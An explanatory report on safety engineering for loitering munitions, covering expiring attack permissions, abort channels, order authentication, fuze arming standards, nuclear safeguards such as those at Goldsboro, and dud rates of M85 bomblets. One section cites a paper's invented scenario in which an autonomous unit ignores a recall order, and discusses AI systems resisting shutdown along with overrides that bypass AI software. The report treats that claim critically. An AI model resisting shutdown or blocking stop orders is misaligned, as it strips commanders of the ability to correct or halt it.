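The memorandum's claim that the bombers could launch "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false goes too far, because the rule protected against a mistaken attack but not against the crash of an armed bomber. B-52s later flew on airborne alert, which kept armed bombers constantly in the air, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 spilled radioactive debris (Burr, 2010). Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, also notes that an Air Force film about its control of nuclear weapons left out the crews' ability to act on their own. He cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, a gap that code locks on the weapons could close. The rule therefore relied on the crews' discipline. A munition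 has no crew on board, so its hardware and software have to enforce the limit.

A munition could also be set to turn back at a certain line unless it receives fresh permission to cross. Its crew could place the line short of the jammed area, where the link usually still works. But if the line were 15 kilometres before the search area, a munition flying at 50 metres per second would begin its search when the operator's information was at least five minutes old.

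### Weapons that treat silence as an order

Some nuclear retaliation plans treat lost contact as a reason to attack rather than stop. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and one possible instruction is to retaliate. The aim is to deter an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the people who could order it. Such a plan works only if losing contact with the government almost always means that an attack has destroyed it.

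Munitions at the front lose contact very often, so if losing contact triggered an attack, ordinary radio trouble would trigger many. Such a "fail-deadly" rule would give the enemy less reason to jam, but the munition would attack when its crew knows least about what is below it.

Scharre uses "fail-deadly" more broadly. He sorts rules for unmanned vehicles that lose contact into three groups. A fail-safe vehicle may attack only targets people have already authorised and may not use lethal force to defend itself. A fail-dangerous vehicle may also use limited force in self-defence. A fail-deadly vehicle may attack targets that nobody has specifically approved. By this classification, a munition that keeps searching for vehicles to attack after losing contact is fail-deadly, even if its designers did not intend the loss of contact to trigger anything. He accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes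 reduce the overall risk to friendly forces, but wants militaries to weigh that benefit against the risk of accidents and hacking.

### What a permission should limit

In its guide for unmanned systems, the U.S. Department of Defense recommends that permissions expire. Under design precept DSP-14, any targets an operator has confirmed should have an expiration time suited to the mission. If communications fail unexpectedly, or after a fault that could affect the safety of an engagement, the weapon should not engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator hasn't selected beforehand.

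The phrase "specific target groups" is ambiguous. It could mean a column of tanks that the operator has seen on camera, in which case the munition must stop looking for new targets as soon as it loses contact. It could also mean any armoured vehicle in the search area, which would let the munition keep searching until its permission expires. A crew should know before launch which meaning the software uses.

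The precept doesn't say how long a permission should last. Suppose that munitions lose contact on reaching the search area, that each takes ten minutes on average to find a target, and that about once an hour something happens that would make the operator call off the attack. If both times follow exponential distributions, the share of munitions that attack under a permission of t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/10)

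and the share that attack before anything has changed is

6/7 × (1 − e^(−7t/60))

The difference between the two is the share that attack too late. For 100 munitions, the illustrative results are:

| Length of permission | Attacks | Attacks the operator would have called off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39 | 1.5 |
| 15 minutes | 78 | 7 |
| 40 minutes (the whole search) | 98 | 13 |

The last row shows what would happen under a standing permission. Extending the permission from 5 minutes to 15 adds about 38 attacks, and roughly one in seven of those comes too late. Extending it from 15 to 40 adds about 20 more, and nearly a third of those come too late. A commander might accept the first extension and refuse the second. On a busy road, where the situation changes every ten minutes, even the first extension would be hard to justify.

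The permission must also last until the dive ends. If it has three seconds left and the dive takes eight, it will expire while the munition is on its way down. The software should therefore start a dive only if the munition can finish it before the permission expires.

Besides a time limit, the guide lets the operator set location as a condition for firing, which works only with an accurate position fix. A limit on the number of attacks matters less for a loitering munition, which can attack only once, than for a drone with several missiles. With a hundred munitions in the air, a limit of one attack each still allows a hundred attacks. A commander who wants no more than ten could authorize only ten munitions to attack and use the others only for surveillance.

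### Old orders and group orders

Messages can arrive late and out of order. Suppose an operator sends the munition an order at minute 14 to resume its search, then a stop order at minute 16. A relay drone delivers the stop order at once but holds the earlier message until minute 19. A munition that acted on whichever message arrived last would start searching again. The U.S. Department of Defense suggests giving every safety-related command a period of validity, limiting how long undelivered messages stay valid, and processing commands in the right order. If each message carried a sequence number, the munition could identify the order to resume as older than the stop order and reject it.

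It makes sense to accept late stop orders more readily than late permissions to attack. An old permission is dangerous because the facts behind it may have changed, whereas holding fire on an old order usually means only a missed target. But an old order to ditch could bring the munition down on troops who have since moved underneath it. The order should therefore specify what it stops. The guide calls for designers to identify the functions an abort can end and include them in the command, so that "stop attacking" and "stop flying" are separate orders.

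Under DSP-8, every unmanned system should have an abort function that puts it into a safe state. If one member of a group fails to act on an order meant for all of them, the operator must be able to abort that one individually. Even a fairly reliable link makes this necessary. If each of 20 munitions has a 95 percent chance of receiving a group order, the chance that all of them receive it is

0.95^20 = 0.36

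so on average one munition misses it. An individual order to each munition that hasn't replied, with the same chance of success, would raise the chance of reaching all 20 to 95 percent. That again assumes independence. If the missing munition is the one nearest the enemy's jammer, it will probably miss the second order as well. The operator also needs to know which munition to address, and the guide suggests giving each weapon its own identifier.

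### Checking who sent the order, and by what route

If a munition obeyed every stop order it received, an enemy could stop it by sending a fake one. The munition therefore has to authenticate the order by checking that it came from an authorised sender. Under the guide's precept DSP-2, a weapon should carry out only valid commands from its authorised controller, report invalid ones and fall back on a set response.

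Authentication can also block a genuine order. A crew might take over from another in mid-flight with an out-of-date code, much as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes for one of its identification modes. A munition with standing permission to attack would then reject the crew's stop order and attack, whereas one whose permission expires would reject their renewal and miss a target. An enemy who forges a stop order wastes a munition, but one who forges a permission could kill people, so a designer who can include only one very strict check should use it on permissions.

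Giving the weapon no communications link would prevent forged orders. Scharre thinks that would be "a strange choice", because harmful software can still get in during maintenance, and the crew would have no way to regain control.

A separate emergency channel is more useful if it doesn't fail whenever the main link does. The U.S. Department of Defense says in precept OSP-10 that aborting a mission may need its own command pathway to prevent common-cause failure. Suppose the main link fails on 60 of every 100 jammed missions. An identical second radio would fail on the same 60. Suppose a more robust radio failed on only 30. If its failures were independent of the main link's, there would be no way to deliver a stop order on 18 missions (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). If it failed only when the main link did, that number would be 30.

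A more robust channel is realistic for stop orders. Scharre notes that jam-resistant links exist but have limited range and carry little data. They might not carry live video well, but a stop order needs only a few characters. Their short range may mean putting the operator in a vehicle nearer the front, which brings its own dangers.

Besides a radio, the two channels may share a battery, antenna or computer, and both may depend on the same tired operator. If the flight computer has frozen, it will not act on stop orders from either radio. OSP-10 therefore also calls for an override separate from the AI software.

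### How much harm comes before someone regains control

Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends largely on how much harm it can do after it goes wrong and before a person corrects it. He calls this its damage potential. It rises with the power of the warhead, the speed of its attacks, the amount of ammunition, the area it can reach and the delay before correction. A person in control often can't prevent the first mistake but can prevent many of the later ones.

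Suppose a drone with eight missiles begins to mistake lorries for tanks and fires every 30 seconds. If the operator needs 75 seconds after the first shot to realise what is happening and stop it, the drone will fire three missiles. If jamming has cut the link, the drone will fire all eight under a standing permission, but only one if it needs new permission for each attack.

Scharre's main example is the Patriot, which killed allied aircrew in 2003 when it shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18. People were in the loop both times, but Scharre notes that the crews could halt the system afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This argument is persuasive for a single battery but less so for the whole force, because another Patriot shot down the F/A-18 eleven days after the Tornado, although Scharre attributes that loss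 to a different and rarer cause.

He also notes that supervised weapons in use when he wrote, such as the missile defences on warships, had people beside them. Operators controlled them through cables, and someone could disable the weapon by hand if the software stopped responding. A munition 30 kilometres away has neither a cable link nor anyone nearby to disable it.

A stop order also takes time to work. These are illustrative figures for an operator who sees the munition dive at the wrong vehicle:

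| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that the vehicle is the wrong one | 3 seconds |
| Decide to stop the attack | 4 seconds |
| Press the switch and send the order | 1 second |
| Check the order and steer away | 2 seconds |
| Total | 10 seconds |

A stop order takes 10 seconds and the munition's dive lasts only 8, so the order comes too late even if the link works perfectly. Faster radios would barely help, because the operator takes 7 of the 10 seconds. It would be more useful for the munition to show its chosen target 10 seconds before it dives, which would give the operator 18 seconds in all. Under the guide, the abort switch should require two separate actions in a set order, to prevent accidents, but the controls should be quick enough for the operator to finish in time.

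Scharre recounts a case from the Kosovo war in which an aircrew had just enough time to divert a bomb. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering the bomb by its infrared camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the bomb in a field, and steered it several hundred metres away. He had nine seconds to notice and decide, and he was already controlling the bomb. An operator watching six munitions at once would probably take longer, and jamming would have left only a frozen picture.

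### When contact comes and goes

When jamming is intermittent, designers must decide when a munition should regain a permission it has lost. In the Modern War Institute article that proposed graded permissions, Burak Oktenli recommends that a weapon "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". It should lose a permission as soon as a required condition fails, and regain it only with good evidence over a sustained period, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator or some combination of these.

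He worries about "permission flapping", in which a weapon switches back and forth between being allowed and forbidden to attack as conditions hover around a threshold. Flapping could let an enemy influence when the weapon is allowed to attack. Engineers prevent similar behaviour in thermostats by setting different temperatures for switching on and off.

Here is an illustrative timeline for two munitions. One regains its permission whenever the link returns, while the other regains it only after 30 seconds of unbroken contact and the operator's confirmation.

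| Time | Link | Permission returns at once | Permission returns slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Working | May attack | May attack |
| 0:20 | Lost | No attack | No attack |
| 0:50 | Back for 5 seconds | May attack | No attack |
| 0:55 | Lost | No attack | No attack; the count restarts |
| 1:25 | Back for 10 seconds | May attack | No attack |
| 1:35 | Lost | No attack | No attack; the count restarts |
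| 2:10 | Back and steady | May attack | No attack |
| 2:40 | Steady for 30 seconds | May attack | May attack if the operator confirms |

Between 0:20 and 2:40, the first munition may attack for a total of 45 seconds, split into three periods. During the two shorter periods, the operator would hardly have time to look at the picture, let alone complete a stop that takes ten seconds.

Oktenli also wants each permission to stay tied to the evidence that justified it. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a tank, the munition loses sight of it behind a barn, and the software then picks up a vehicle on the other side. It may be the same tank, but because the track has broken, the old approval shouldn't carry over to the new track.

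Suppose a munition regains permission to attack only after 30 seconds of unbroken contact. If the times between dropouts follow an exponential distribution with an average of two minutes, a new period of contact has a 78 percent chance of lasting that long. If the average is 20 seconds, the chance is only 22 percent, and the munition may spend most of its search without permission. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a shorter delay than a munition searching near civilians.

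Research in other fields gives his untested proposal only partial support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, also recommends that a machine resume work only after the problem has gone and someone has renewed its authority. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a simulated policy restricted software agents promptly when conditions worsened suddenly but left them with too much authority when the same decline was gradual. A rule of that kind could fail to restrict a munition whose position error grows by a few metres every second, so the munition also needs a fixed limit on that error.

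### Could a weapon refuse to stop?

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns that a munition might receive a valid stop order and still disobey it. The paper describes a "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because it treats the order as interference with its mission. In the paper's invented scenario, commanders recall an autonomous unit as a crisis eases, but the unit ignores the recall because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

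The idea that an AI system might resist being switched off comes from a 2015 theoretical paper, which Colijn and Podar cite. A system that chooses actions to best achieve a goal will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off, so its plan can come to include avoiding shutdown. Colijn and Podar report no test in which a weapon did this, and they overstate the point when they write in their summary table that AI "resists shutdown".

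To resist a stop order, the software would have to connect the order with its chances of success and have some way to block or ignore it. A program that labels vehicles and steers towards them has no plan in which being switched off would be a setback. Software that receives a broad goal and plans its own mission comes closer to meeting these conditions, particularly if it can also change its own settings.

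A stop order can fail because it never arrives. The Reaper that crashed in 2017 never received the new route that its pilot's screen showed as transmitted, and nothing on board had resisted the change. A weapon may keep going because the order was lost, because it was rejected or because the machine resisted it. These cases can look the same from the ground, so investigators would need the weapon's own records to tell them apart.

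OSP-10 describes a separate override that bypasses any AI function that would otherwise prevent an abort, so by 2021 the Pentagon's guide had allowed for software that might block a stop order. The override still needs a signal, which jamming can block, but an expiring permission ends without one. If a simple counter outside the AI software controls whether an attack can go ahead, the permission ends even if the order is lost or the software would not have acted on it. This protection fails if the AI software can reset the counter or renew its own permission, so a reviewer should check exactly which parts of the system can do either.

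## Keeping the warhead from arming by accident

An expiring permission limits when the munition may attack, but it can't stop a warhead from detonating in its crate, in the launch tube or above the crew. The fuze has to prevent that. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing, writes that most of today's fuze rules exist because soldiers and civilians died. Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent signs of launch before a fuze could arm.

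### A barrier inside the fuze

The explosives in a munition form a chain called the explosive train. It starts with a small, sensitive detonator and ends with the main charge, which is far more powerful but hard to set off. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes how the US Navy's fuze designers put a solid barrier between the two. If heat or a knock sets off the detonator by accident, the barrier stops the shock from reaching the main charge. Arming the munition moves the barrier out of the way.

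The Navy considers a fuze that arms when it shouldn't to have failed, even if nothing explodes. Under the US fuze standard's strict definition, quoted in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), a fuze counts as armed once its barrier would let through 0.5 percent of detonations, or 1 in 200.

The barrier must also stay in place until the weapon is a safe distance from its crew. If the munition's fragments are dangerous out to 200 metres and it climbs away at 50 metres per second (illustrative figures), the fuze must not arm for at least four seconds. Fowler accepts a shorter distance in some cases, because an enemy who survives to shoot back may be more dangerous to the crew than the fragments.

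Some electronic fuzes have no moving barrier. They contain only explosives that are very hard to set off, and switches keep the necessary electrical energy away from them until arming.

### Two separate signs of launch

A fuze has to distinguish a launch from a bumpy lorry ride, so it needs at least two independent safety features. Each blocks arming until it detects a different physical sign of launch, and at least one must respond to something that happens after the weapon has begun to move.

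Fowler warns designers against choosing a sign of launch because it is easy to detect. A battery starting up inside the weapon is poor evidence of a launch, since batteries sometimes start by accident. He also wants the fuze to measure the launch directly. In a quiz for fuze engineers, Lalbahadur includes a proposal in which the munition's guidance computer reports the launch acceleration to the fuze. Lalbahadur treats this as invalid and lists as one possible reason that the fuze doesn't measure the acceleration itself. A fault could make the computer send the same report while the munition was still in its crate.

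Launch acceleration has worked well as a sign that a missile has been launched. By 1999, the US Navy had put more than 175,000 devices of one family into service without a safety failure, and Fowler gives much of the credit to the use of this sign. A loitering munition fired from a tube also accelerates hard, but a small drone that lifts off gently may accelerate no harder than it would in the back of a lorry. Its designers have to find other signs of launch, which may be easier to confuse with rough handling. Bombs pose a similar problem, and Fowler says this tends to make their fuzes more complex than those of guided missiles.

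American reviewers now have less time to check such designs. A September briefing by the Defense Standardization Program (2026) quotes a 2025 memo in which the Pentagon promises cheap, expendable drones for every squad and gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. Boards can still refuse a request, so the deadline doesn't lower the standard, but it leaves little time to look for a hidden connection between two safety features.

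### One in a million, if the features are independent

The American standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316. Its current edition, Revision F, dates from 2017, and the US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) keeps it in force. Redington gives these limits for launched munitions:

| Period | Accidental arming | Accidental detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
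| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The often-quoted figure of one in a million therefore applies only to arming before launch. It is also a rate per fuze, so an army with five million fuzes that only just met the limit should expect about five failures.

Under the previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, engineers calculated failure rates up to a safe distance or to the point where friendly forces no longer needed protection. A shell passes that point within seconds, but a loitering munition may spend minutes above friendly trenches, so a reviewer should extend the calculation to cover that part of the flight. The standard's clause on this mentions friendly forces and equipment but not civilians.

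No programme can confirm a rate of one in a million by testing alone. If n tests produce no failures, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would take about three million tests. Even the Navy's 175,000 devices, counted as one trial each, show only that the rate is below about 1 in 58,000. With two independent features, each needs a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests to show:

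0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Fowler stresses that this multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. If a tenth of each feature's failures came from a shared cause, the combined rate under the beta-factor model would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

One of his examples is a fuze that waits for two electrical signals, one showing that the crew has committed to a launch and the other that the missile has made its first manoeuvre. Both signals are steady voltages, so one stray voltage could imitate both, even though they indicate separate events. Dropping the missile in its crate could likewise open two mechanical locks that both respond to a jolt.

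Revision F added a definition of common-cause failure. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a briefing on the draft, distinguishes it from common-mode failure, in which parts fail in the same way but perhaps for different reasons. If a fire left one switch stuck open and another stuck closed, the failures would have the same cause but different modes, and a reviewer who looked only for identical failures would miss them.

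### Separate orders to arm and to fire

The U.S. Department of Defense's guide for unmanned systems addresses accidental firing in precept DSP-4, under which the commands to arm and to fire should be separate messages, each produced by a distinct action. The weapon should act on them only if they arrive in the correct sequence, so a stray command to fire does nothing if no command to arm came before it. The two messages should not both originate on the platform that launches the weapon, so that a fault on board can't produce both.

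DSP-4 also calls for designers to keep the firing circuit unpowered until as late as possible. A short circuit can't launch a drone's missile if the firing circuit has no power. In another of the guide's examples, a defensive weapon detects a false radar image and could fire because its power is already connected.

Under the same precept, AI functions cannot control the systems that release or set off weapons, and they should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming. Read literally, this rule is hard to reconcile with an autonomous weapon, whose software decides when to attack. But the guide allows the "control entity" that sends the arm and fire messages to be either a person or software. The most plausible reading is that software may order an attack but may not change the conditions under which the warhead can arm. The munition's recognition software could then choose a vehicle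 and start the dive, while the fuze independently checked that the munition had been launched.

Jamming makes it hard to decide when to send the arming order. If the operator has to send it when the munition reaches the search area, jamming can block the order, and the munition will dive with a warhead that can't detonate. Sending it soon after launch, while the link still works, may leave the munition circling with an armed warhead for forty minutes. DSP-4 doesn't resolve this. It seems to be written for a vehicle that launches a separate weapon, but a loitering munition is both the vehicle and the weapon.

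### Why a barrier is easier to trust than software

A metal barrier has few ways to fail because its behaviour depends on its shape, strength and position. Engineers can test for these failures directly by heating the barrier, dropping it and setting off detonators behind it. Recognition software is harder to test because its output depends on millions of numbers set during training and on whatever the camera sees. Passing a test on 10,000 pictures is weak evidence of how the software will handle a scene that none of them showed. Retraining can also change its behaviour in cases that it used to handle correctly.

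US Army fuze reviewers get around this by assuming the worst. Redington explains that an analyst can give software a failure probability of 100 percent if a reliable safeguard stands between it and the warhead. If that safeguard fails once in a million times, the combined rate is

1 × 0.000001 = 0.000001

The safeguard meets the limit however bad the software is, so the analyst doesn't have to trace every path through the program. But this holds only if the software can't affect the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard has two features that each fail once in 1,000 times, and the software can switch one of them off. The analyst must then assume that it will, and the safeguard's failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000.

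For this reason, the draft of Revision F that Janow presented called for designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other processes. Any component they couldn't isolate, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the fuze standard. The flight computer already has motion sensors, so using it to control arming would avoid the cost and weight of a separate device, but under this rule its software would have to pass a fuze safety review.

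Barriers can fail too, for example if a worker leaves one out during assembly. Fowler wants the design either to make this impossible or to ensure that the warhead can't detonate if the barrier is missing. Redington writes that most of the unexpected failures he has seen in 40 years involved people. In one case, certified components failed because someone had marked them with the word "pass".

### Always and never

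*MIL-STD-1316E*, the fuze standard, does not cover nuclear weapons, but their designers have taken these ideas furthest. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never detonate otherwise. These demands conflict because every lock that prevents an accident is another part that can stick and keep the weapon from working when ordered.

Conventional fuzes must also work when needed without arming by accident, though the reliability requirement is less strict. Fowler writes that the required reliability may be as high as 99.5 percent, which still allows 5 failures in 1,000, each of which can leave an unexploded warhead on the ground. His limit for accidental arming is 5,000 times stricter than that failure rate.

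Crews kept the fissile material in early nuclear weapons apart from the explosives until they needed it. A 1987 history by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described the resulting safety as "visible and almost absolute", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In the late 1950s, the United States introduced bombs with the material sealed inside, which were ready for use much sooner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a detonation required four separate control mechanisms and called the risk of accidental detonation negligible, but a 1959 Sandia study described safety at high readiness as a matter of "playing percentages".

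### The bombs that fell at Goldsboro

In early 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Both were set to "safe", but the break-up pulled out safety pins that normally stayed in until someone released the bombs on purpose, and both began the sequence that leads to detonation.

One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. According to the National Security Archive, its arm/safe switch, still in the safe position, prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so a battery it needed never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts. A crash could therefore defeat the safeguard that had kept the first bomb from exploding. The Archive originally named the wrong bomb as the closer call and corrected this after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

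Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted by KVPR, 2013). Jones concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for B-52s on airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

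The last switch worked, but that doesn't show that four layers were enough, because the layers weren't independent. The pins came out, the bomb fell and its parachute opened, just as in a deliberate drop. Requiring several signs of release protects against an accident only if the accident can't produce all of them.

### Strong links, weak links and code locks

After B-52 crashes in Spain and Greenland, American officials adopted a stricter limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the risk could be no more than one in a million per year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. Divided equally among 10,000 weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year, which is far too low to verify by testing. So designers needed safeguards whose behaviour in a crash or fire they could predict from simple physical principles.

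Designers enclose the warhead's firing electronics in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A switch called a strong link stays open, blocking current through the barrier, until it receives a particular pattern of signals. A damaged cable may carry enough current to fire the warhead, but it is very unlikely to produce the pattern. If the pattern has 24 signals and each can take one of two forms, a random sequence of 24 has a 1 in 2^24 chance of matching, or about 1 in 17 million. Faults aren't always random, and a loose wire may switch on and off regularly, so designers choose irregular patterns. If a weapon has two strong links, each needs a different pattern so that the same one can't close both.

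A fierce enough fire could damage a strong link so badly that it lets current through. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails under less heat or force. They put the two close together so that the same fire affects both. By the time the strong link fails, the weapon should no longer work. A shared cause can make other safeguards fail together, but in this design it helps keep the weapon safe, as long as the weak link fails first.

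A code lock, or permissive action link, stops people from using the weapon without authorisation. A strong link can't do this because its pattern need not be secret, only unlikely to occur by accident. Sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions" by people with access to the bombs were already a concern in the 1959 Sandia study. The drawback of a code lock is that a crew with a genuine order can't carry it out without the code.

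Designers could give cheap munitions at least a weak link, which is a part that the fuze needs to work and that fails early in a fire. A burning ammunition lorry would then be less likely to contain working fuzes, but the explosives could still burn or detonate from the heat.

Despite these ideas, nuclear safety improved slowly. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts couldn't calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident, and they identified four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that because no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, there was time for more studies and gradual improvement, which experts at Sandia found disturbing. The absence of detonations was weak evidence of safety because the record included the Goldsboro accident.

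### A working fuze on the wrong target

The fuze is supposed to let a weapon arm once it has launched properly and reached a safe distance. Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally don't cover the part that detects the target, so meeting them doesn't ensure that the weapon attacks the right vehicle. The U.S. Department of Defense deals with wrong targets in a separate precept, DSP-6, which requires whoever controls the weapon to validate the target and get permission before firing.

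In the earlier example, one in four of the vehicles that the recognition software would attack at a high threshold was a tractor. A perfect fuze would arm and detonate on a tractor just as it would on a tank. Making accidental arming ten times rarer would therefore protect the munition's crew without reducing the danger to the tractor's driver.

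## Disarming weapons that miss, crash or are lost

A fuze that has armed properly can still fail to set off the warhead, and a munition that loses its motor may come down far from any target. Both failures leave explosives on the ground where a farmer or a disposal team may find them. By then the radio is probably broken and can't receive a stop order, so designers need another way to make the munition harmless.

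### Destruction, neutralisation and deactivation

The usual definitions come from a treaty on mines and booby-traps, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and is better known as Amended Protocol II. It defines three kinds of device:

| Device | What ends the danger | What must still work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism destroys the munition | The mechanism and usually a detonator | Fragments |
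| Self-neutralisation | An automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable, for example by moving a barrier back into the fuze | The mechanism | Intact explosives |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | Nothing | Intact explosives |

Self-deactivation comes closest to disarming a weapon by default, because the battery runs down even if the crash destroys the radio, clock and software. The other two devices need a mechanism that survives the crash and then works.

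A dead battery makes a lost munition safer only if the fuze needs the battery to fire. Many grenades and mortar bombs have mechanical fuzes, which need no electricity and can set off the explosive years later. The battery also has to run out soon, and a munition's flight battery may not. As an illustration, suppose it holds 250 watt-hours, enough to run the motor at 300 watts for 50 minutes. If the munition crashes with a tenth of that energy left and the fuze electronics draw a hundredth of a watt, the fuze could stay live for 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks. A circuit that drained the remaining energy at 10 watts would empty the battery in two and a half hours. A separate small battery for the fuze would also work and would be simpler to test.

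A deactivated munition still contains explosives, which a fire could set off or someone could reuse. It also looks just like a live one, so a disposal team has to treat it as live.

### How many mines may stay live

Under Amended Protocol II, no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and each mine must have a self-deactivation feature as a backup. With both devices, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

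The limits cover all anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rockets or aircraft, as well as those laid by hand outside marked and fenced areas that soldiers watch. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need similar devices only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no figures for them.

Out of 1,000 mines that just meet the first limit, 100 fail to self-destruct. Only one of those may still work after 120 days, so the backup may fail in 1 percent of the remaining cases:

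0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This assumes that the two devices fail independently. Suppose that 5 of the 100 mines failed to self-destruct for a reason that also disables the backup. The backup then fails on all 5 of these and on 1 percent of the other 95:

5 + (95 × 0.01) = 5.95, or about 6 in 1,000.

A shared cause that affects only 5 percent of the failures therefore leaves six times as many live mines as the limit allows. Cold weather could be such a cause, because a freezing battery may be too weak to fire the self-destruct charge on day 30 but also drains more slowly and can recover in spring. A dead battery also prevents self-destruction, but this shared cause is harmless if the fuze needs the same battery, because the mine then can't explode when someone steps on it.

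The limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so mines with a compliant design can still exceed the limits in the field. The limits also cover only activated mines, so neither figure includes mines that failed to activate when they landed, although these still contain explosives.

The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes close to it or touches it. A crashed loitering munition doesn't meet that definition, but a drone that landed beside a road and waited for a lorry to set it off probably would.

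### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

The best field test of this kind of backup involves the M85, an Israeli bomblet about as wide as a golf ball. A single artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each should detonate on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. Several manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1 percent of such bomblets failed to explode. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent.

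In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern compared these claims with a Norwegian army trial and with what the Israeli army left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006. King is a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

| | Norwegian trial, 2006 | Three sites in Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Bomblets | 9,408 | At most 392 |
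| Duds | 104 | 42 |
| Failure rate | 1.1% | 9.6% to 12.2% |
| How researchers counted | Sensors recorded each detonation above a gravel field | Searchers counted duds and worked out the number of shells from the metal parts left on the ground |
| Share of duds that had armed | 9% | About half, including duds from other sites |

The Lebanese figures leave out shells that failed to open properly. At one site, three such shells left 43 duds among 147 bomblets, and including them would have raised that site's failure rate from 12 to 25 percent.

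The three sites are a small, non-random sample. King and colleagues acknowledge that clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, which pushes the rate up. But the effect seems too small to explain the gap. At the Norwegian rate, a shell that left any duds would leave 1.3 on average, or 2.6 percent of its bomblets. The searchers might also have missed shells whose parts someone had carried away, but they found signs of no more than eight shells, and the Israeli army would have had to fire nearly 80 at the three sites to leave 42 duds at the Norwegian rate.

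At one site outside the detailed survey, a clearance organisation estimated a lower failure rate of 1.5 to 3 percent after a quick visit, but recommended a full search because it expected to find more duds. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study during negotiations on a ban, and the researchers opposed an exemption for bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms. But they published their counts for each site, and the Norwegian trial had already found a failure rate above the promised 1 percent.

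### Why the backup helped so little

The M85 bomblet's main and backup ways of detonating aren't independent, because both use the same detonator and neither works until the bomblet has armed. In the Norwegian trial, 95 of the 104 duds had never armed fully, so the backup couldn't work.

The trial also barely tested the backup self-destruction device, because the impact fuze worked so well on the hard gravel. Only 35 bomblets armed, hit the ground and failed to explode on impact. The device set off 26 of them, or 74 percent. Without it there would have been 130 duds instead of 104, so it reduced the number of duds by only a fifth.

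In Lebanon, about half of the duds had armed, so both the impact fuze and the backup had failed in roughly 5 of every 100 bomblets. If the backup had worked 74 percent of the time, as in Norway, the impact fuze would have had to fail on nearly one bomblet in five, which is hard to believe on mostly stony ground. A bad detonator is more likely, because it would disable both. King and colleagues also suspect a faulty explosive part in the duds that had armed and showed no damage.

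The study found several other causes of failure. Some bomblets had damaged one another as they left the shell, or had been hit by fragments from a neighbour. A larger propellant charge also strains the fuzes more by making the shell spin faster. In the trial, the failure rate rose from 0.92 percent with the smaller charge to 1.47 percent with the larger one. The Israeli army may have used an even larger charge, but another increase of that size would still leave the rate far below 10 percent. The Lebanese bomblets were also six or seven years older than those in the trial, though according to the study this probably made little difference. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

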